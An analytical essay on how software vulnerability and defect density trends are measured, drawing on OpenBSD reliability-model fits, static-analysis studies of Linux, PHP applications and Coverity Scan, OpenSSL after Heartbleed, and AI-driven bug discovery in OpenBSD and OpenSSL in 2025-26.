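Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, returned to OpenBSD with eight years of data and again found the rate falling. He also found that some kinds of discovery were not independent of one another, even after he merged the obvious clusters. One discovery can lead to the next, for example when someone who finds a mistake in one file looks for the same mistake elsewhere. He therefore declined to fit a model of vulnerability discovery to the data, although he and Schechter had done so a year earlier.

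### Musa's curve

A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how dependable a program is becoming. Engineers designed these models for faults that turn up more or less at random during testing and use. Applying them to vulnerabilities means treating each report as a failure, even though people do not search for vulnerabilities at random.

The simplest model that Rescorla tried, Goel-Okumoto, assumes that a program starts with N faults and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the number left. If searchers find 5% of the remaining faults each month, a program with 100 faults yields five in the first month and slightly fewer in the second. The rate after time t is N·b·e^(−bt), where b is the fraction found per unit of time. Every discovery lowers the rate by the same amount, and after N discoveries the rate is zero.

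Ozment and Schechter tried seven models on the gaps between their reports. Only one, Musa's logarithmic model, both fitted the data acceptably and did acceptably well at predicting each gap from those before it. In this model every discovery lowers the rate by the same *percentage*. If λ₀ is the rate at the start, μ the number found so far and θ a constant, the current rate is:

λ = λ₀e^(−θμ)

Since λ is also the speed at which μ grows, this can be solved for time:

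μ(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ(t) = λ₀ ÷ (1 + λ₀θt)

The idea behind it is plausible. People find the conspicuous flaws first, so early repairs reduce the rate a lot. Later repairs reduce it only slightly because they remove flaws that hardly anyone would have found.

The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start of the study (one every 20 days) to 0.024 at the end (one every 42 days). Ozment and Schechter also report a "purification level" of 0.676, on a scale where 1 means a program has no vulnerabilities left. They interpret this as an estimate that people had found 67.6% of the baseline vulnerabilities.

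### Running the estimate on to 2026

If 87 vulnerabilities are 67.6% of the total, the total is about 129, and about 42 remained in November 2005. Forecasters would like to have such an estimate because it implies that the old code will eventually have no vulnerabilities left.

The fitted curve gives a different answer. Over the study's 2,739 days, the rate fell by a factor of 0.051 ÷ 0.024 = 2.125. So 1 + λ₀θ × 2,739 = 2.125, which makes θ about 0.0081. Each report therefore lowered the rate by about 0.8%. With these values, the curve gives 94 reports by the end of the study, reasonably close to the actual 87 given that the published rates are rounded.

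By 7 April 2026, another 7,446 days had passed. On the same curve, the rate would have fallen to 0.0098 a day, or about 3.6 a year, and people would have reported about 111 more baseline vulnerabilities since 2005. Choosing θ to match the 87 actual reports more closely lowers that to about 105. The curve's cumulative count passes the supposed total of 129 in the summer of 2010 and keeps rising.

The two answers conflict because Musa's model has no finite total of vulnerabilities. Each discovery lowers the rate by a fixed percentage, so the rate never reaches zero, and the logarithm in the formula for μ grows without limit. The 87 vulnerabilities therefore cannot be 67.6% of a total. Ozment and Schechter give no formula for the purification level, so it is hard to know what total it is based on. The level does not follow from the 53% fall in the rate. In a Goel-Okumoto model, that fall would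 mean that 53% of the vulnerabilities had been found and about 77 were left, but Ozment and Schechter report that such exponential models did not fit their data.

So the same 87 dates are compatible with 42 vulnerabilities remaining, or 77, or no fixed number at all. These three readings differ little over the study period but enormously afterwards. The tests that Musa's model passed do not help to choose between them, because predicting the next gap, typically a few weeks long, is much easier than predicting the next twenty years. The study gives good evidence of the decline from 58 reports to 28. The 67.6% figure deserves far less weight, even though it looks the most like a forecast.

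### A crash hidden in the network code

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for bugs in OpenBSD (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The model first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated, and read the code, ran it and tried to confirm suspected bugs. A final copy checked the resulting reports and discarded trivial ones. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious bug they found let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network connections, and the runs produced several dozen other findings.

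The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet traffic in the right order. When some data go missing, a feature called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiving machine report which later stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender only has to resend the missing parts. OpenBSD keeps a list of these missing parts. Each incoming report gives the start and end of a stretch that arrived, and the code checked that the end was plausible but not the start.

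By itself this was usually harmless. But TCP numbers its data with 32-bit integers that return to zero after about 4.3 billion, so "before" and "after" become ambiguous when two numbers are half the range apart. An attacker could choose a start about 2.1 billion away from the real data, so that OpenBSD's comparisons placed it both before the gap and after everything already acknowledged. The system would then delete the only gap in its list and, in the same pass, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the machine by writing to an invalid address.

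OpenBSD (2026) released a tiny patch on 25 March. It rejects a start before the data already acknowledged, and checks that a gap is still on the list before attaching another. Just below the second change is an old comment in which a programmer wrote that the last gap is there "(and it's not NULL)".

Other experts had seen that comment. Check Point Research's *TCP SACK security issue in OpenBSD CVE-2019-8460* describes a different flaw in the same function that let an attacker make the list of gaps so long that the machine wasted time searching it. OpenBSD's developers responded by limiting the list to 128 gaps. Check Point Research's technical entry on that flaw reprinted the lines that would cause the crash, including the comment. Security researchers had studied the function closely enough to find one vulnerability but missed another a few lines away.

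### Which release introduced it?

Carlini and colleagues call the bug 27 years old and note that OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. The bug is not one of the 42 vulnerabilities supposedly left in the baseline, although the baseline also dates from 1998.

OpenBSD's list of changes between releases 2.3 and 2.4 mentions SACK only in an entry for tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic. The list for the next release, 2.5, includes the addition of SACK to the system's own TCP code, switched on by default. The developers added it in November 1998, and release 2.5 is dated 19 May 1999, exactly a year after the baseline (OpenBSD, 1999).

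OpenBSD's developers revised the SACK checks several times later in 1999, so the crash may not have been possible in exactly this form until release 2.6. Ozment and Schechter use the earliest date when in doubt, which puts the bug in 2.5. It cannot have been in 2.3, because that release had no SACK code.

Adding the flaw to the study's table would raise the count for release 2.5 from six to seven, and the reported density from 21.8 to about 25 per million lines of code. The reported figure was too low even though release 2.5 had been under scrutiny for more than six years when the study ended.

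Whether the flaw belongs in the table depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, points out that OpenBSD labelled the patch a "reliability fix", and doubts that anyone ever exploited the flaw. OpenBSD still advertises only two remotely exploitable holes in its standard installation in 30 years. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers could have crashed machines repeatedly and perhaps brought down company networks. Ozment and Schechter excluded nothing for being too mild, so they would have counted the flaw if any of their sources had listed it. It is plainly a vulnerability for an owner whose policy requires the machine to stay running.

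### What the AI search means for the 2006 estimate

The crash was not in the baseline, so it has no bearing on whether 42 vulnerabilities remained there. The several dozen other findings might, but Carlini and colleagues do not say how old those flaws are or how many would count as vulnerabilities under the rules of the 2006 study. If, purely for illustration, there were 36 findings and a tenth were baseline vulnerabilities, Claude would have found about as many in a few weeks as Musa's curve predicts for a whole year.

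Even finding many old vulnerabilities in 2026 would not show that the curve was wrong about earlier years. The curve projects the number of reports by assuming that people keep searching much as they did between 1998 and 2005, and a thousand runs of a capable model in a short time break that assumption. A rise in the rate of discovery in 2026 would therefore not mean that OpenBSD's old code had become worse. Ozment warned in 2007 that a new tool for finding vulnerabilities, or a new type of vulnerability, could quickly make such estimates obsolete.

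The crash is better evidence against the looser inference that old code must be nearly free of flaws once reports about it have become rare. OpenBSD's developers audit their code more than most, and outsiders had published a flaw in the same function, yet the bug lasted about ten times as long as the median of 2.6 years. One such case cannot show how many others exist, but it does show that the long tail in Musa's model, where some flaws are so hard to notice that they survive for decades, is realistic. It also gives some reason to prefer that model's open-ended curve to the finite total of 129.

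Carlini and colleagues say the successful run cost under $50, but they stress that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the fair figure is the $20,000 for the whole search. A volunteer project with a sponsor could still afford that, and so could a criminal. In this case the defenders learned of the flaw first, and they released a patch 13 days before Anthropic described it publicly.

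To test the figure of 42, someone would have to repeat the work of 2006 by tracing every OpenBSD vulnerability reported since November 2005, including those Claude found, back to the release that introduced it. Finding more than 42 from the baseline would refute the estimate. A lower count would not confirm it, because some vulnerabilities may still be hidden and OpenBSD's developers will have removed others before anyone found them, as they replaced old code over the past twenty years.

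## Scanning many projects with automated tools, 2001 to 2020

Ozment and Schechter dated 140 vulnerabilities by hand, which limited them to one operating system. A static analysis tool can scan millions of lines of code in a few hours, so researchers can compare hundreds of projects, or hundreds of versions of one project. Static analysis also avoids right censoring, because the tool inspects last week's code in the same way as code written ten years ago. Its counts don't jump when an organisation changes what it publishes, as the Linux developers did in 2024 when they began issuing their own CVEs.

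The drawback is that these tools count alerts, some of which are false alarms and many others harmless. The tools also miss any kind of fault that nobody has written a rule for. The companies and researchers who publish these counts usually call the alerts "defects" or "vulnerabilities". Their averages range from 0.25 to 28 per KLOC, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tools.

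### Linux, ten years apart

In 2001 Andy Chou and colleagues at Stanford University published *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, for which they ran automatic checks on Linux versions 1.0 to 2.4.1. One check looked for code that uses a pointer (a stored memory address) without making sure it is valid. Device drivers, the code that operates hardware such as network cards, had error rates up to seven times those of the rest of the kernel. The newest quarter of the files had up to twice the error rate of the oldest.

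Chou and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing the number of errors by the number of places where the checker had looked for one, such as every use of a pointer that might be invalid. This method is unusual, but it is fairer than dividing by lines of code, since a thousand lines of constants offer few chances to make a mistake.

Ten years later Nicolas Palix and colleagues repeated the checks on versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.33, released between late 2003 and early 2010 (*Faults in Linux: Ten Years Later*, 2011). The kernel more than doubled in size over that period, and faults per line fell. Drivers still contained the most faults, but file systems and processor-specific code now had higher fault rates.

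Palix and colleagues had to write their own versions of the checks, so their comparison with 2001 is less exact than their comparison among the 2.6 versions. The fall within the 2.6 series is good evidence about these particular kinds of fault, but part of it reflects the kernel's growth. The first study may also have contributed to the improvement in drivers, because it prompted much work on making them more reliable.

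A different tool showed a similar distribution of faults. Coverity (2011) found fewer alerts per KLOC in Linux's network drivers (0.61) and file systems (0.65) than in the core kernel (0.95). "Staging" drivers, which the Linux developers do not yet consider ready, were an exception at 0.97. Coverity suggested that kernel developers were reluctant to change code they knew to be stable just to clear a tool's alerts.

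### Coverity's changing yardstick

Chou later co-founded Coverity, which sells static analysis tools. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security paid the company to scan open-source software. The resulting service, Coverity Scan, produced the longest published series of defect density figures from a scanner.

Coverity's first scan found an average of 0.434 alerts per KLOC across 32 packages and 17.5 million lines of code. Chelf already noted in *Measuring software quality* that Coverity was giving the alerts to the packages' maintainers, so measuring the code would also change it.

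Coverity's *2008 Open Source Report* (2008) held the tool fixed more carefully than any other report in the series. Coverity scanned every project with version 2.4.0 of its Prevent software and the same 12 checkers, although customers could already buy version 3.10. Across 250 projects, average density fell from 0.30 in each project's first scan to 0.25 in its latest, which Coverity gives as a 16% reduction. These averages give a project of 6,493 lines the same weight as one of five million. Weighted by size, and with false alarms included, density fell from 0.253 to 0.197, or 22%.

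Most of the improvement seems to have come from repairs. Developers removed more than 8,500 defects in two years, but the number of outstanding alerts that nobody had marked as false fell by only about 2,600. If both counts cover the same projects and checks, developers also added roughly 5,900 new defects. Density fell because they were fixing defects faster than they added them, which is not evidence that they had started to write cleaner code.

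The next year's report also gave a 16% fall, this time over three years and 280 projects, according to The Register's *Open source code quality improving* (2009). If the two figures are comparable, defect density did not fall further in the third year, even though developers had fixed another 2,700 defects.

By 2010, the published totals could be used to calculate more than one defect density. Maxwell's *Cracking The Code On The Mobile SW Supply Chain* lists 49,654 defects identified and 15,278 fixed in 61 million lines of code. The density is 0.81 defects per KLOC if all identified defects are counted and 0.56 if the fixed ones are excluded.

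At the start of 2011, Coverity was scanning different projects with different versions of its software. During that year it moved the active projects to a new analysis engine, Coverity 5, which had many new checkers and improved versions of old ones. It also changed how it counted defects for some projects, and it restricted its published densities to alerts of high or medium impact. Coverity stated that the results could not be compared directly with earlier years and that its year-on-year trends would restart with the 2012 report.

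The interpreter for the PHP programming language, a program of about 540,000 lines, began 2011 with 14 open alerts and ended the year with 97, although its developers had fixed 210. This means that 293 new alerts appeared during the year. Some must have come from new code, but Coverity attributed the general rise in open alerts that year to its new checks.

The 2012 report, which Coverity (2013) announced in May, put open-source software at 0.69 defects per KLOC and proprietary software at 0.68. A year later Synopsys, which had by then bought Coverity, reported 0.59 for open-source programs in C and C++ in *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014). The last row of the table comes from Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015).

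| Code scanned | Open-source sample | Open source, alerts per KLOC | Proprietary, alerts per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 32 packages | 0.43 | – |
| 2006 to 2008, Prevent 2.4.0 | 250 projects | 0.30, falling to 0.25 | – |
| 2011, Coverity 5 | The 45 most active projects | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 2012 | Projects using Scan | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2013, C and C++ only | 741 projects | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 2013, with Java and C# | 260 million lines | 0.66 | 0.77 |
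| 2014, with Java and C# | 2,650 projects | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The open-source figures show more than twice as many faults per line in 2014 as in 2008. TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects* reported the rise but cautioned that the figures might not be comparable, since Coverity was testing far more code. The figures show an improvement if the comparison starts in 2012.

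The open-source average rose by half between 2011 and 2012, from 0.45 to 0.69, probably because the 2011 average covered only the 45 most active projects. Stricter checks in the engine are a less likely cause of the whole rise, because they should also have raised the figure for Linux, which was in both samples but rose only from 0.62 to 0.66.

Synopsys concluded in 2015 that open source and commercial software had both continued to improve, because average defect density had fallen from 0.66 to 0.61 for open source and from 0.77 to 0.76 for commercial code. Both changes are smaller than the margin of plus or minus 0.09 that Synopsys gives for the averages in a footnote.

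### Ten times cleaner in five days

Coverity's defect density also depends on how developers handle the alerts. It excludes alerts that they have fixed or have dismissed as false or intentional, so a team can lower its density without changing any code.

BRL-CAD, a modelling program that the US military has used for decades, had 1,840 alerts in about 840,000 lines of code when its developers met in January 2012. Five days later it had 186, and its alert density had dropped from 2.2 to 0.22 per thousand lines. The team was closing an alert every 87 seconds and had to stop reviewing one another's changes on the second day. When Coverity described the event, about 300 of the 1,620 fixes had been fully validated.

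The developers found many faults that could crash the program, but they still could not locate a bug they knew was in the code and had hoped to find. The five days of work would not have hindered an attacker who knew of a fault that the tool's rules did not cover.

### Fourteen web applications, measured twice

Two studies of PHP web applications come close to a controlled test of how a new tool affects a trend. *Security of Open Source Web Applications*, by Walden, Doyle and colleagues, scanned 14 popular programs, including WordPress and the software that runs Wikipedia, using one version from each week between the summers of 2006 and 2008. Version 5.1 of a tool called Fortify found 13 categories of vulnerability in these programs. The most common was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser.

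Their 2009 paper reports that alerts per KLOC fell from 8.88 to 3.30. A 40% drop in alerts and a 61% rise in lines of code contributed almost equally to this 63% fall. Without the growth in code, density would have fallen only to 5.3. Some of the new lines came from libraries that two projects had merged into their code.

The total also doesn't show that density rose in eight of the 14 projects. Most of the fall in cross-site scripting came from three programs. One of them, the webmail program Squirrelmail, lost most of its alerts in a single revision that changed how it handled input. This is a real improvement, but it does not look like a general trend among programmers.

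Two years later, Doyle and Walden studied the same 14 programs again in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security* and extended the period to 2010. They used a newer version of Fortify that could recognise 73 categories in PHP code. They also replaced their line counter because it gave different results when run twice on the same code. The new one ignored lines that held only a bracket or a declaration.

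| Study | Year of the code | Lines | Alerts | Alerts per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walden and colleagues | 2006 | 872,319 | 7,750 | 8.88 |
| Walden and colleagues | 2008 | 1,404,178 | 4,628 | 3.30 |
| Doyle and Walden | 2006 | 684,654 | 19,253 | 28.12 |
| Doyle and Walden | 2007 | 782,870 | 17,404 | 22.23 |
| Doyle and Walden | 2008 | 864,113 | 24,529 | 28.38 |
| Doyle and Walden | 2009 | 980,029 | 24,707 | 25.21 |
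| Doyle and Walden | 2010 | 1,182,917 | 23,613 | 19.96 |

For the 2006 code, the second study has 2.5 times as many alerts as the first and 22% fewer lines, so its density is more than three times as high. For the 2008 code, it has 5.3 times as many alerts and 38% fewer lines, so its density is almost nine times as high. The conversion rate between the two studies' densities was therefore not stable.

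The original finding did not hold under the new set-up. Between 2006 and 2008, the overall density of these 14 programs fell by 63% with the first set of tools and rose by 1% with the second. Doyle and Walden write that both versions of Fortify showed the same trends for those years, which may be true of individual projects but is not true of the totals. One possible reason for the difference is that developers had been fixing faults that the older tool could detect while adding others that it could not.

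The fall in density from 28.12 to 19.96 over four years is more trustworthy because it was measured with one tool. Without the two worst programs, density still falls, from 11.12 to 8.43. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year (from 2007 it is only 10%), and density rose in six of the 14 programs.

Walden and colleagues also tried to predict which projects would improve. They scored each project from 0 to 4 for signs that its developers took security seriously, such as an address for reporting flaws, and the score correlated strongly (0.67) with the change in density up to 2008. For the four years to 2010, the correlation was only 0.21 and no longer statistically significant.

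Doyle and Walden's comparison does not support their conclusion that web applications were less mature than traditional software. For traditional software they used Coverity's figure of about one alert per KLOC, but Coverity had called comparing its densities with those of other tools "a useless exercise", because tools look for different faults and raise different numbers of false alarms. Walden and colleagues checked 298 of Fortify's alerts by hand and found 18% to be false, far too few to explain the twentyfold gap. The programs also differed in language and purpose, and Fortify's survey of Java programs had found 17.72 alerts per KLOC.

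Walden and colleagues also found no correlation between a project's alert density and its number of entries in the public National Vulnerability Database. The number of entries did correlate with the project's popularity (0.53), as one would expect if attackers and researchers spend their time on the programs that most people use.

### One tool run over five years of changes

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, ran its own tool, CodeQL, on every change to several thousand popular projects over five years. It used the same engine and rules for old and new changes, a precaution missing from the comparison between the two PHP studies. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) reports that a line written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016.

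Using the same tool throughout rules out better checkers as an explanation for the result. It also deals with right censoring, which would badly distort a count of published flaws over so short a period. GitHub estimated that a vulnerability typically goes unnoticed for about four years (it acknowledged that this is probably too long), so most flaws in code from 2020 would have been missing from the catalogue that year.

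This result is consistent with Coverity's falling densities because Coverity counted the alerts outstanding in a body of code, while GitHub counted the alerts introduced with each new line. If programmers always introduce one alert per thousand lines but go from repairing none to repairing half, the outstanding density of new code falls from 1 to 0.5 alerts per thousand lines. The distinction matters for a forecast because a repair rate depends on people continuing to make repairs.

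CodeQL's rules cover the kinds of fault that its developers knew about, so a flat line means that programmers were still making familiar mistakes at the old rate. If they were also making new kinds of mistake, the true rate was rising. The bias could run the other way if the rules recognised the popular libraries of 2020 better than those of 2016, because recent code would then attract more alerts, hiding any real improvement. GitHub's text gives no margin of error or false alarm rate, so modest changes in either direction remain possible.

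Even so, this is the most direct evidence in the group on whether programmers were writing cleaner code, and it goes against the idea of a steady decline in defect density. The data end before programmers used AI to write much code.

### Who enrols and who stays

All of these samples favour maintained software. Of the 250 projects in Coverity's 2008 figures, just over 120 had developers working on the alerts. The 2011 average covered the 45 most active projects, and in 2015 Synopsys again chose the most active ones. Its commercial figures come from companies that had bought the tool. Walden and colleagues required at least 100 weeks of recorded changes, which excluded projects abandoned early.

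Selection alone can produce a downward trend. If a sample contains ten projects of equal size, five with 0.5 alerts per KLOC and five with 1.5, the average is 1.0. If the five worse projects are abandoned and drop out of the sample, the average falls to 0.5 although no code has changed. The abandoned programs may still be in use, and nobody is repairing them. Attackers can target them, so the average for maintained projects is a poor guide to how exposed the world's computers are.

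New projects, however, raise the average because they arrive with a backlog that no one has yet worked through. Coverity Scan grew from about 300 projects to more than 5,100 by July 2015, so its average could rise even if every project improved. Coverity saw a related effect among its customers in 2011, when makers of safety-critical products had 0.32 alerts per KLOC and other companies had 0.68. It attributed the difference partly to the first group having used the tool for longer.

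GitHub's choice of popular projects raises the same question, because GitHub does not say when it judged their popularity. If it did so in 2020, the sample omits projects that were popular in 2016 but have since faded. If those projects were worse than average, omitting them would make the older code look better than it was and could hide an improvement.

### The share of applications with a flaw

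Later figures from security companies often give the percentage of applications with at least one flaw. ITPro's *Software vulnerabilities are declining, but third-party risks still linger* reports that Synopsys found vulnerabilities in 97% of its tests in 2020, 95% in 2021 and 83% in 2022. The tests were mostly simulated attacks on running software. The article calls the vulnerabilities serious, but the yearly figures evidently cover every severity level, because it also reports that 92% of tests over the three years found some vulnerability and only 27% found a high-severity one.

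Such a percentage depends on the size of the applications as well as on their density. If flaws fall at random and an application has λ of them on average, the chance that it has at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

λ must be about 3.5 for P to be 97%. If a company then splits every application into two halves and tests each half separately, the density stays the same but λ falls to 1.75. P then falls to 83%, which matches the full decline that Synopsys reported.

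Real applications vary much more than this model allows, and Synopsys' figures don't show that its customers were splitting theirs. But applications elsewhere did change in this way. Veracode, which scans its customers' software, found in *State of Software Security* that a typical organisation was submitting more than 17 new applications a quarter, up from about five a decade earlier. Veracode suspected a move to microservices, in which developers build a product from many small programs. Applications in JavaScript, Python and .NET had become smaller, while those in Java and C++ had stayed about the same size.

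Veracode also reports that the share of third-party libraries in use with a known flaw fell from 35% in 2017 to 10% in 2021. This probably reflects better choices of library and faster updates, and it should help against attackers who rely on published flaws. The figure does not cover unpublished flaws. The median application was scanned less than once a month in 2010 and several times a week in 2021, so customers' habits changed along with their software. Like the other samples, this one covers only applications still in active use.

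In ITPro's article, Michael Man of Veracode describes a "general downward trend in the number of flaws introduced over the years". That seems to conflict with the flat trend in GitHub's data. Both could be right if Veracode counts flaws per application and applications are getting smaller, or if its paying customers improved while open-source projects did not. Man adds that applications get less attention as they age, and that flaws build up until 70% of applications have them.

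### What a sound scanning study would hold constant

In a better study, researchers would choose the projects at the beginning of the period and keep all of them to the end. If developers abandoned a project, the researchers would keep scanning its last version for as long as people used it. They would report separate figures for maintained and abandoned code, and weight projects by size or number of users, using the same rule every year.

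The researchers would run one version of one tool, with one set of rules, on every past version of the code. When a better tool came out, they would rerun it on the whole history and publish both series. This would not take much hardware, since Doyle and Walden scanned more than 100 million lines with five ordinary servers. The researchers would also have to use the same line counter throughout and count bundled libraries and generated code separately. For some kinds of fault, they could do as Chou did and divide the number of faults by the number of places where one could occur, instead of by the number of lines.

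Researchers would also need to check a random sample of alerts from each year without knowing the year, since a tool's false alarms may become more or less common as programming styles change. They would count new alerts and repairs separately, and keep some checks secret from the developers. If the density of the secret kinds of fault fell as fast as that of the published kinds, the code was probably improving in general, but if only the published kinds fell, developers were just fixing the faults they knew the tool checked for.

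Even then, the researchers would know only the trend in faults that one tool can detect. To check whether true defect density followed the same trend, they could test the tool on vulnerabilities that people found by other means and whose origins are known, such as the 140 that Ozment and Schechter traced through OpenBSD. If the tool flags a fifth of those introduced in 1998 and of those introduced in 2003, the trend it shows might be accurate. But a tool that flags a third of the older group and a tenth of the newer would show a decline even if true density had not changed.

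## OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

A sound scanning study keeps the search constant so that only the code can change. Nearly the reverse happened with OpenSSL in 2014, when far more people began looking for vulnerabilities in it while its code changed much less. Reports then jumped, which shows how much discovery effort alone can raise the count.

OpenSSL is the free encryption library that OpenBSD added in release 2.4. It mainly implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) examines the project before and after Heartbleed. Walden had earlier co-written the studies of PHP applications.

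### Heartbleed

TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys.

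The Heartbleed flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL since March 2012. When it became public on 7 April 2014, an estimated 24% to 55% of popular websites using TLS were exposed. At the time, OpenSSL had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Its developers had been fixing code flagged by Coverity's scanner in 2006, but there is no mention of the scanner in their records between January 2009 and May 2014.

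Within months of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for two full-time developers and a security audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

### Three periods of reports

Walden counted 177 vulnerabilities up to the end of 2019. The severity scores in the table run from 0 to 10.

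| Period | Vulnerabilities | Per year | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| Last four years before Heartbleed | 28 | 7.0 | 5.45 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from the middle period were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already there before Heartbleed, when OpenSSL's record looked good because hardly anyone was searching. Of the 150 vulnerabilities in the older code that were known by the end of 2016, people had found at most 64 (43%) by the end of 2013. Growth in the code cannot explain the surge, since a clean-up in 2015 made the library about 11% smaller.

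The average of 4.0 a year before 2014 is a poor baseline because it covers 16 years, while OpenSSL's records of vulnerabilities start only in 2002. The rate after 2016 was almost double that average, but about the same as the rate in the last four years before Heartbleed.

### Why the reports fell again

By 2017, searchers may have found most of the old flaws or lost interest. OpenSSL's developers may also have become better at keeping new flaws out. The yearly totals fit all of these explanations.

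Walden's other data are evidence against a simple loss of interest. Changes to the code rose from about 46 a month to about 169 after Heartbleed, and developers were still acting on Coverity's alerts in 2019. Google's OSS-Fuzz service was also testing the library. But fuzzing found all 16 vulnerabilities for which OpenSSL recorded a discovery method, and a fuzzer that has run on the same code for years tends to find fewer and fewer bugs, even if a different method would find many.

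Development practices clearly improved. The number of unit tests, which check small pieces of the program, rose from 42 to 152, and two reviewers had to approve every change. It is harder to show that this made new code safer, because the five flaws in newer code are weak evidence. There was little such code by 2016, and people had less than three years to search it.

The best sign that a codebase can run out of vulnerabilities to find seems to come from *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021). It traces 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL in April 2014 but were found only after July. All 59 were found by the end of 2016, as though the old code then had none left.

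This is probably an artefact of the records. Support for version 1.0.1, the last major version released before Heartbleed, ended on 31 December 2016. OpenSSL's recent advisories list only supported versions as affected. If its developers did the same in 2017, an old flaw discovered that year would have appeared to date from version 1.0.2, released in 2015.

Searching the old code again with a new method would better separate these explanations. If few defects remained in that code, even a much stronger search should find little. Testing whether practice had improved would require comparing old and new code at the same age, using the same search.

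### One vulnerability per thousand lines

Blessing and colleagues also calculated how many CVEs each major version of OpenSSL introduced for every thousand lines it added.

| Version | Released | Net lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 2005 | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 | 2010 | 15,510 | 12 | 0.77 |
| 1.0.1 | 2012 | 18,766 | 33 | 1.76 |
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 22,236 | 25 | 1.12 |

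They summarise this as about one CVE per thousand lines, roughly 150 times OpenBSD's average reported density. Version 1.0.1, which introduced Heartbleed, has the highest figure, perhaps because it received the most attention. The figure for 1.0.2 may include older flaws that are recorded against it by default. Blessing and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between lines added and CVEs, but the rank correlation in the table is only 0.4. With only four versions, neither value would be strong evidence.

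Part of the gap between OpenSSL and OpenBSD comes from how Blessing and colleagues counted lines of code. They subtracted deleted lines from added ones, so a version that replaced 10,000 old lines with 10,000 new ones would count as adding nothing. OpenSSL had 269,179 lines in April 2014. Dividing Walden's 177 vulnerabilities by that total gives 0.66 per thousand lines, still a hundred times OpenBSD's figure. Counting only the 64 vulnerabilities reported before 2014 reduces the density to 0.24, or 36 times OpenBSD's. The extra searching after Heartbleed therefore accounts for almost a factor of three.

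Vulnerability density also depends on what the software does. Much of OpenSSL handles data that strangers send over the internet, so a mistake there is more likely to be a vulnerability, and more people look for it. Many of OpenBSD's programs never receive such data. Ozment and Schechter also merged related flaws, which lowered their count. Blessing and colleagues applied a single method to four systems and found a much narrower range: 1.19 CVEs per KLOC for OpenSSL, 0.45 for Mozilla's cryptographic library NSS, 0.40 for Ubuntu Linux and 0.29 for the network analyser Wireshark.

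Reporting habits alone can create a large gap in recorded vulnerabilities between programs that share most of their code. After Heartbleed, OpenBSD's developers created LibreSSL from OpenSSL's code, and Google created BoringSSL from it. The public database recorded six CVEs for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL up to 2020. Blessing and colleagues examined the code and found that 44 of the 59 old OpenSSL vulnerabilities also affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL. A density based on the database would have been too low by a factor of at least seven for LibreSSL and at least 35 for BoringSSL.

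These two projects also test whether smaller programs are safer. LibreSSL removed 22% of the code and 25% of the vulnerabilities, which is roughly proportional. BoringSSL removed about two thirds of the code but only 41% of the vulnerabilities, so known flaws were about 1.8 times as dense in the remaining code as in the original. Google had kept the parts its products needed, which may be where flaws are most common or where people search hardest. This slightly weakens Buterin's hope for a small secure core, because cutting code may remove a smaller share of the flaws than of the code.

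### AI searches in 2025 and 2026

The new search came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. AISLE reports that its system found three flaws in OpenSSL between 9 and 16 August 2025. When OpenSSL (2025) published them on 30 September, they were three of the library's four CVEs with 2025 numbers. AISLE found 13 of the 14 CVEs that OpenSSL eventually published with 2025 numbers, according to the company's tally in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.

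The table covers the main announcements from January to August 2026. Its figures come from OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4*, Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, OpenSSL's advisories from June (OpenSSL, 2026) and mid-August (OpenSSL, 2026), and Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*.

| Date | Vulnerabilities | With credit to an AI company or model | High severity |
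|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 April | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 June | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| 13 August | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 August | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 2 |

AISLE received most of the credits up to April. In June, seven of the ten went to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, and in August all three went to the security firm Trail of Bits working with OpenAI. The total of 30 is only a rough guide to AI's contribution, because an employee of an AI company may find a flaw by hand and other researchers may use AI without mentioning it.

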